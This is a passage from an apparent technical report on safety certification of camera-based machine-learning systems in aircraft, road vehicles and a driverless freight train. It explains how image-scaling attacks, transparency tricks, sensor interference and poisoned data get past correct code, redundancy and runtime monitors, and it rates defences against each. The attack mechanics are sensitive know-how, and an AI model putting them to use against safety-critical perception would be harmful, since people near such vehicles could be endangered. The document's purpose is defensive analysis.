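|---|---|
| High-level requirements | Shrink each 896×896 frame to 224×224 with bilinear scaling |
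| Low-level requirements | Calculate each output pixel from the four nearest source pixels, using stated weights |
| Source code | The loops that read the pixels, apply the weights and store the results |
| Executable code | The compiled program on the aircraft's processor |

Developers must trace every requirement to the code and every part of the code to a requirement. Tests must cover all the requirements and all the code. At level A, testers also have to show that each condition in a decision can change the decision's outcome by itself. The software must be deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same output.

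This process finds many of the faults that attackers exploit. A resizer that writes past the end of its memory would probably fail a test with unusual image sizes. A reviewer should also notice source code that checks for a secret trigger, because that code matches no requirement. If a compromised compiler added the check, it would be harder to find because it would never appear in the source code.

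### A correct resizer can still permit the attack

Suppose a bilinear resizer with a kernel two pixels wide shrinks the row 200, 40, 40, 200, 200, 240, 240, 200 to two pixels. The requirements specify an output of 40 and 240, so testers would report a bug if the resizer returned two light grey pixels instead. But 40 and 240 is also the output the attacker wants, having made the row by changing four pixels in a plain light grey one.

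More testing of the same kind would not help. The preprocessor runs the same lines of code on an attack image as on an ordinary photograph, so testers can reach full code coverage without trying an attack image. Deterministic preprocessing also makes the attack more reliable, because the same file produces the same hidden picture every time.

Testers can't try every image either. *Challenges in Using Neural Networks in Safety-Critical Applications*, by Forsberg, Lindén and colleagues, gives the example of a 512×512 image with 2²⁴ possible colours per pixel, which allows 2 to the power of about 6.3 million different images. Testers have to sample, and a random sample of photographs will almost never contain a scaling attack.

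The requirement "Use bilinear scaling" specifies a method, but the designers wanted a small picture that shows the same thing as the large one. Forsberg and colleagues recommend building assurance arguments on three properties: intent, correctness and acceptability. Intent means that the developers have properly captured what the product is supposed to do. The resizer is correct, so the fault lies in its requirements, which do not capture the intent.

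Conventional assurance works well once someone writes the missing requirement. For a reduction by a factor of 4 in each direction, the requirement could be that no source pixel contributes more than an eighth of any output pixel's value. Area scaling passes because each source pixel contributes a sixteenth. OpenCV's bilinear method fails because some source pixels contribute a quarter, and nearest neighbour fails because some contribute the whole value. A tester can measure this by resizing a series of black images, each with one white pixel (value 255) in a different position. With area scaling, the brightest output pixel will always be about 16. With the other two methods, it will be 0 if the resizer skips the white pixel, and otherwise about 64 for OpenCV's bilinear method and 255 for nearest neighbour.

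The requirement would have to apply to every image size the system accepts, because the weights change with the scaling ratio. It would not stop text hidden in broad light and dark areas, or differences that resizing erases.

Other attacks exploit similar gaps. OpenCV discards the alpha channel by design, so it will pass a test against its documentation. The camera receiver that drops a corrupted line and moves the next one up may also be following its specification. In both cases, someone has to decide that the specified behaviour is unsafe before a test can fail.

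### Aviation rules in late 2026

The aviation industry began by looking for gaps in its existing standards. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), written by an industry committee, reviews why those standards can't be relied on for machine learning. A resizer involves no learning, so this kind of review can easily leave it grouped with the software that existing standards already handle.

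The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) takes a broader view in the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, which Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* dates to 6 March 2024. The paper treats the network and the surrounding hardware and software, which can include preprocessing, as one unit. EASA also expects applicants to identify security risks that could affect safety, including threats specific to machine learning. The paper therefore covers both preprocessing and malicious inputs, but it is guidance, not law.

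Binding rules are still being prepared. EASA published a proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). EASA describes it as a response to Chapter III, Section 2 of the EU's AI Act, which requires high-risk AI systems to be protected against attacks such as adversarial examples and poisoned training data. A second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. In a paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA (2026) still described the third issue of its concept paper as "proposed".

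The industry's own standard for machine learning, ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, has also taken years, with the committee starting work in 2019. *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025), from the European standards body EUROCAE, invited comments on a draft until mid-September 2025. Slides from SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) gave a target publication date of June 2026, while EUROCAE listed 31 December 2026. Like EASA's concept paper, the draft groups a network with the ordinary components that support it.

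Aviation deals with attackers mainly through a separate security standard, DO-326A (ED-202A in Europe). It covers "intentional unauthorised electronic interaction", which includes malware and forged data but excludes physical attacks and electromagnetic jamming. It would therefore cover an altered resizer or a crafted file sent over a network, but not sound that shakes a camera's motion sensors, and probably not a pulse that corrupts the signal in its cable.

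Learning assurance, which applies controls like those of DO-178C to training, can also miss scaling attacks. Forsberg and colleagues describe a process, from a report by EASA and the company Daedalean, in which developers check the training, validation and test data as part of the design. They consider the risk of attacks during training low if developers follow the process properly. But reviewers would find pictures hidden by a scaling attack only if they checked the images after preprocessing.

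### Road and cybersecurity rules

Road vehicles have separate standards for different causes of harm. ISO 26262 (second edition, 2018) covers malfunctions, such as software bugs and hardware faults. It grades software from A to D, with D the most critical, and requires traceability and coverage much as DO-178C does. A bilinear resizer that works as specified has not malfunctioned, so the standard does not cover harm it causes.

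ISO 21448 (2022) covers harm that occurs without a malfunction, for example because a camera or algorithm has limits that its designers overlooked. This comes closer to the problem with resizers. The standard applies if a car fails to detect a pedestrian because their finely striped jacket happens to produce false bands after downscaling. It excludes cybersecurity threats, so it doesn't cover an image built to have the same effect.

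ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) extends both approaches to artificial intelligence. It covers AI systems as well as the trained models inside them, so a manufacturer can include the resizer in the analysis. It mainly addresses errors and insufficiencies rather than attacks.

ISO/SAE 21434 (2021) covers attacks, and engineers who follow it identify what an attacker could damage, how, and with how much effort. The risk ratings by Kühr and colleagues show that the standard can accommodate attacks on preprocessing. UN Regulation 155, which many countries apply when they approve new types of vehicle, requires manufacturers to manage such risks. Its list of threats includes manipulating the information that a sensor collects, such as by holding a magnet near a gearbox sensor.

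| Document | Main subject | Where preprocessing fits | Deliberate attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DO-178C | Aircraft software | Ordinary software | Outside its subject |
| DO-326A/ED-202A | Aircraft security | Any system an attacker could reach electronically | Electronic attacks only |
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | Machine learning in aviation | Can be in the same unit as the network | In scope |
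| ED-324/ARP6983 (draft) | Machine learning in aviation | Can be in the same unit as the network | Mainly a matter for DO-326A |
| ISO 26262 | Malfunctions in road vehicles | Ordinary software | Left to cybersecurity standards |
| ISO 21448 | Limits of a system that works as specified | Part of the sensing function | Excluded |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Errors of AI systems in road vehicles | Can be part of the AI system | Not its main subject |
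| ISO/SAE 21434 | Cybersecurity of road vehicles | Any electronic component | In scope |
| UN Regulation 155 | Approval of vehicle cybersecurity | Any electronic component | In scope, including false sensor data |

### A driverless freight train

Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023) argue in *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks* that regulators could already certify freight trains that run on open track at up to 120 km/h without a driver or other staff. They limit the claim to that speed because nobody has published reliable error rates for camera-based obstacle detection at higher speeds.

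The design by Peleska and colleagues confines machine learning to a few functions that interpret the surroundings, most importantly obstacle detection. A conventional controller decides when to brake, and existing signalling equipment keeps other trains off the track. Engineers can certify both under the established European railway standards. For obstacle detection, Peleska and colleagues add ISO 21448 and ANSI/UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products.

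The obstacle detector consists of three modules. Each module has two channels with separate cameras, processors and power supplies. One channel might use a neural network and the other conventional image recognition. If the two channels disagree, the module reports the more cautious result and raises a warning. If the three modules disagree about whether there is an obstacle, the train makes an emergency stop.

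The safety calculation multiplies the error rates. Suppose each channel misses 4 percent of obstacles. Then:

- Both channels of a module miss the same obstacle with a probability of 0.04 × 0.04, or 0.0016.
- All three modules miss it with a probability of 0.0016³, or about 4 in a billion.
- If the detector faces an obstacle or a degraded image twice a day, a dangerous miss occurs about 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ times per hour.

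The limit for this function is 10⁻⁷ per hour, so the design passes by a factor of almost 300. With two modules, it would narrowly fail, at about 2.1 × 10⁻⁷. The 4 percent figure was assumed, not measured on the proposed system, although Peleska and colleagues note that published error rates were no lower than 2 percent.

The safety analysis depends on the channels making mistakes independently. Peleska and colleagues support this assumption with the channels' separate hardware and a statistical test of whether the two recognition methods rely on different pixels. Bad weather could affect all the cameras, so each one checks for frames that do not change (fog) or look like random noise (snow or a sandstorm). Apart from recognition errors, the analysis leaves out software faults in the sensors and recognition programs because developers must follow the strictest railway safety level, which typically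 includes proofs that the design is correct.

An attacker does not appear in this analysis. Peleska and colleagues do recommend testing the network for adversarial examples, but as a check that similar pictures get similar answers. Attacks on preprocessing could enter at several points:

- **The scene.** All the cameras look along the same track, so a bright light ahead could disturb the exposure of every channel at once. The result would be neither a frozen frame nor random noise, so the cameras' own checks might miss it.
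- **The camera cables.** A device that injects false frames or electromagnetic pulses would have to affect all six channels to hide an obstacle. The separate wiring is a real obstacle here, especially given the short range of the pulses in published tests.
- **The image software.** The design calls for different cameras, processors and recognition programs, but does not require different decoding or resizing libraries. If the channels share a library, one malicious update could alter all six.
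- **The training data.** Hidden pictures could make several networks learn the same mistake if their developers drew on the same poisoned collection.

A proof that the resizer is correct would not reveal any of these problems, because they lie in the gap between its specified and intended behaviour. Peleska and colleagues expect no such gap in the planning and braking software, since formal models describe it completely. This may be true of braking logic, but a resizer is described just as completely and still has the gap.

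Even rare attacks that affect all the channels together could exceed the limit of 10⁻⁷ dangerous misses per hour. With two obstacles or degraded images a day, that limit allows a dangerous miss in about one case in 830,000. A fleet of 1,000 trains running day and night would reach the limit with 0.88 misses a year, so one successful attack in a year would exceed it. The limit was not designed for attacks, whose frequency nobody can estimate from past weather or wear, but the comparison shows how much the safety margin depends on assuming that the channels fail independently.

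An attacker who only wants to disrupt the railway has a much easier task, because a false obstacle in one channel creates a disagreement and stops the train. Peleska and colleagues suggest that two out of three modules could decide once error rates are lower. This would reduce unnecessary stops, but an attacker could then hide an obstacle by deceiving fewer channels.

### Other kinds of sensor

Sensor fusion, which combines data from different kinds of sensors, is often recommended because such sensors should be harder to deceive at the same time. A scaling attack or a purple band across a camera image does not affect radar or LiDAR (which measures distances with laser pulses).

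There is little evidence that combining sensors, known as fusion, protects against these attacks. *The Next Frontier in AV Security* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) reviewed 48 studies of attacks on the perception of self-driving vehicles. In 41, the attacker manipulated the input to a sensor. Only seven examined systems that combine sensors. Sixteen proposed defences based on fusion but gave no evidence that fusion would stop the attack they described. Only 15 included real-world tests.

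Some of the seven studies found that an attacker does not need to deceive every sensor. Cheng and colleagues disrupted fusion by attacking only the camera. Hallyburton and colleagues attacked only the LiDAR, adding false points that were consistent with what the camera showed. According to Gupta and Passerone, this attack was evaluated on five models covering three types of fusion.

Khan and colleagues also simulated an attack on both sensors. They pasted a picture of a pedestrian into a street scene and added a matching cluster of points to the LiDAR data. The detector reported a pedestrian with a score of 0.74, compared with 0.43 for a real car in the same scene. This result falls well short of proving their claim that current redundancy checks are insufficient against coordinated attacks. They show one successful example and give no success rate. Their background section lists the detector,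 PointPillars, as a LiDAR method, and they don't report results with only one sensor's data falsified, so the false pedestrian might have appeared without the picture.

A physical version of the attack would be difficult. The attacker would need a line of sight from 10 to 100 metres away, rough knowledge of how the two sensors are aligned, and timing accurate to within 10 to 50 milliseconds. The attack would also use infrared light to stay invisible to people, and many car cameras filter that out.

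Fusion adds its own preprocessing. Many systems use stored calibration data to match each LiDAR point to an image pixel. If a camera has a focal length of 1,000 pixels and an attacker shifts its stored position sideways by half a metre, LiDAR points on a pedestrian 20 metres away would land 25 pixels to one side, about the pedestrian's width in the image. The system might then treat the pedestrian and the points as two separate, low-confidence detections. Khan and colleagues found no studies of attacks that degrade perception gradually, and suggest research on slowly corrupted calibration.

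Other sensors can't check everything a camera reports. LiDAR can confirm that there is a sign beside the road, but it generally can't confirm whether the sign shows 30 or 80, or what colour a railway signal is. A digital map or a radio message from the signalling system could provide a second source, if the attacker has not altered that too.

### Monitors that watch the system as it runs

Runtime monitors check for problems while the system is working, and many do this by measuring the network's uncertainty. Forsberg and colleagues describe methods that run a network several times with random parts switched off, or compare several networks, and treat disagreement as a warning. These methods can help when the input is unlike the training data. But a scaling attack can give the network a clean, ordinary picture of the wrong thing, so the network may show little uncertainty.

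Monitors for hardware errors have the same limitation. A system might run three copies of a network and take a majority vote, in case radiation changes a value in one processor's memory. If all three copies receive the same false image, the vote will be unanimous. Forsberg and colleagues also describe a small second network that detects such errors from the main network's output, but a false image causes no such error because the main network still calculates correctly.

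Another monitor, by Gruteser and colleagues, uses conventional image analysis to confirm the objects that a railway system's neural network has detected. Peleska and colleagues cite it as a way to judge at runtime whether a detector can be trusted. Because it examines regions where the network has already found something, it offers little protection against an attack that hides an obstacle. It could expose a false obstacle, but only if it uses image data that the attacker has not altered.

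A monitor therefore needs its own path to the original image, branching off before the step under attack. A full-size copy helps against an unsafe resizer but not against sound that blurs the image as the camera captures it.

The front end can also supply warnings. In the freight-train design, if a camera receiver flagged a damaged frame, the module could report a failure and the controller could slow or stop the train. The train would then be delayed rather than risk a collision, but the attacker could also use this response to delay it at will.

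### Proofs that include preprocessing

Formal verification uses mathematics to prove that a program has a certain property for every permitted input. Proofs about neural networks usually start from the array that the network receives. For example, the method that Peleska and colleagues use to divide images into classes takes an image whose pixel values have already been normalised to the range from 0 to 1. They tried it on a small network that reads handwritten digits. They plan to estimate the remaining error rate from random samples of images, which gives little information about images that an attacker chooses.

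Extending a robustness proof to include a resizer can be straightforward. If the weights for each output pixel are positive and add up to one, changing every source pixel by at most 8 levels changes every output pixel by at most 8. A network that is provably robust to changes of 8 levels at its own input is then robust to the same changes in the full-size image. OpenCV's bicubic method has some negative weights, and at a ratio of 4 it can turn a change of 8 levels into about 15, so the network would need a proof that covers the larger change.

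However, a scaling attack may change a few pixels by 160 levels, so this proof does not cover it. To cover it, the property would have to allow large changes to a small share of the pixels. With nearest-neighbour scaling at a ratio of 4, an attacker who can rewrite one pixel in 16 controls the network's whole input. No useful classifier can have the property then, so an attempt to prove it would fail and reveal the weakness. With area scaling, the same attacker could move each output pixel by at most 16 levels, and a proof might be possible.

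Verification can therefore find an unsafe resizer, but only if someone first describes the attack mathematically. This is easier for a resizer than for lens flare, an ISP whose design is secret, or a vibrating camera.

### Would a proper security analysis be enough?

There is a good case that the existing standards suffice. ISO/SAE 21434 does not limit which components can be considered as targets of attack, and UN Regulation 155 mentions false sensor data. ISO 26262 requires safety and cybersecurity teams to exchange information, so the security team can pass on what it finds. Once there is a requirement for the resizer, the safety team has excellent tools for checking that the product meets it.

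Ordinary safety analysis can also find some weak points without considering an attacker. In the taxiing aircraft, no common failure is allowed to mislead both camera-based components, but both use the left camera. An analyst looking for common failures should notice the shared camera and examine its whole front end. On this view, a manufacturer that overlooks preprocessing has applied the standards badly, and adding another standard would not help.

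The opposing argument is that nothing directs the analyst to the right question. ISO/SAE 21434 describes how to do an analysis but contains no requirement about kernel widths or transparency. A security team may concentrate on stolen keys and network access, while a safety team sees a resizer that has passed all its tests. The machine-learning team often starts at the network's input. Each team can do its job competently and leave the resizer's security to the others.

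The freight-train argument shows that this can happen. Specialists wrote it, and they recognise that correct code does not guarantee safe behaviour, but they apply the point to training data and not to the software in front of the network. It is one research report, though, and a real certification application would probably include a separate security file.

For road vehicles, the second case supports better guidance more than a new standard, since the current standards already cover these attacks. A short list of known attacks on preprocessing, with a testable requirement for each, would close much of the gap. Aviation has a further problem because its security standard excludes physical attacks, so an applicant could follow it fully without considering sound or light aimed at a camera.

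### Which measures work against which attacks

The table rates four kinds of measure. "Correct code" means software that meets its specification and has passed full testing. The monitor receives only the same array as the network. The ratings for other sensors are mostly judgements, because researchers have hardly tested sensor fusion against attacks on preprocessing.

| Attack | Correct code | Other kinds of sensor | Monitor on the network's input | Specific measure | Main evidence |
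|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling attack that hides a picture | Missed | Partly covered | Missed | Stopped by area scaling | Experiments, including adaptive attacks |
| Difference that resizing erases | Missed | Partly covered | Missed | Partly covered by a monitor with the full-size image | Proof and tests on image pairs |
| Hidden picture using transparency | Missed | No help with uploaded files | Missed | Stopped if people and the network use the same opaque copy | The blending formula |
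| Memory fault in a decoder | Partly covered | No help with uploaded files | Missed | Partly covered by isolation and fewer file formats | Published faults and fixes |
| Sound or electromagnetic interference | Missed | Partly covered | Partly covered | Partly covered by shielding and by flagging damaged frames | Measured attacks, but mostly untested defences |
| Adversarial example designed around preprocessing | Missed | Partly covered | Partly covered | Partly covered by a robust resizer, which leaves the network's own weakness | Experiments |
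| Altered code or settings | Partly covered | Partly covered | Partly covered | Partly covered by signatures and reference images | Attacks on phone apps; reasoning about defences |
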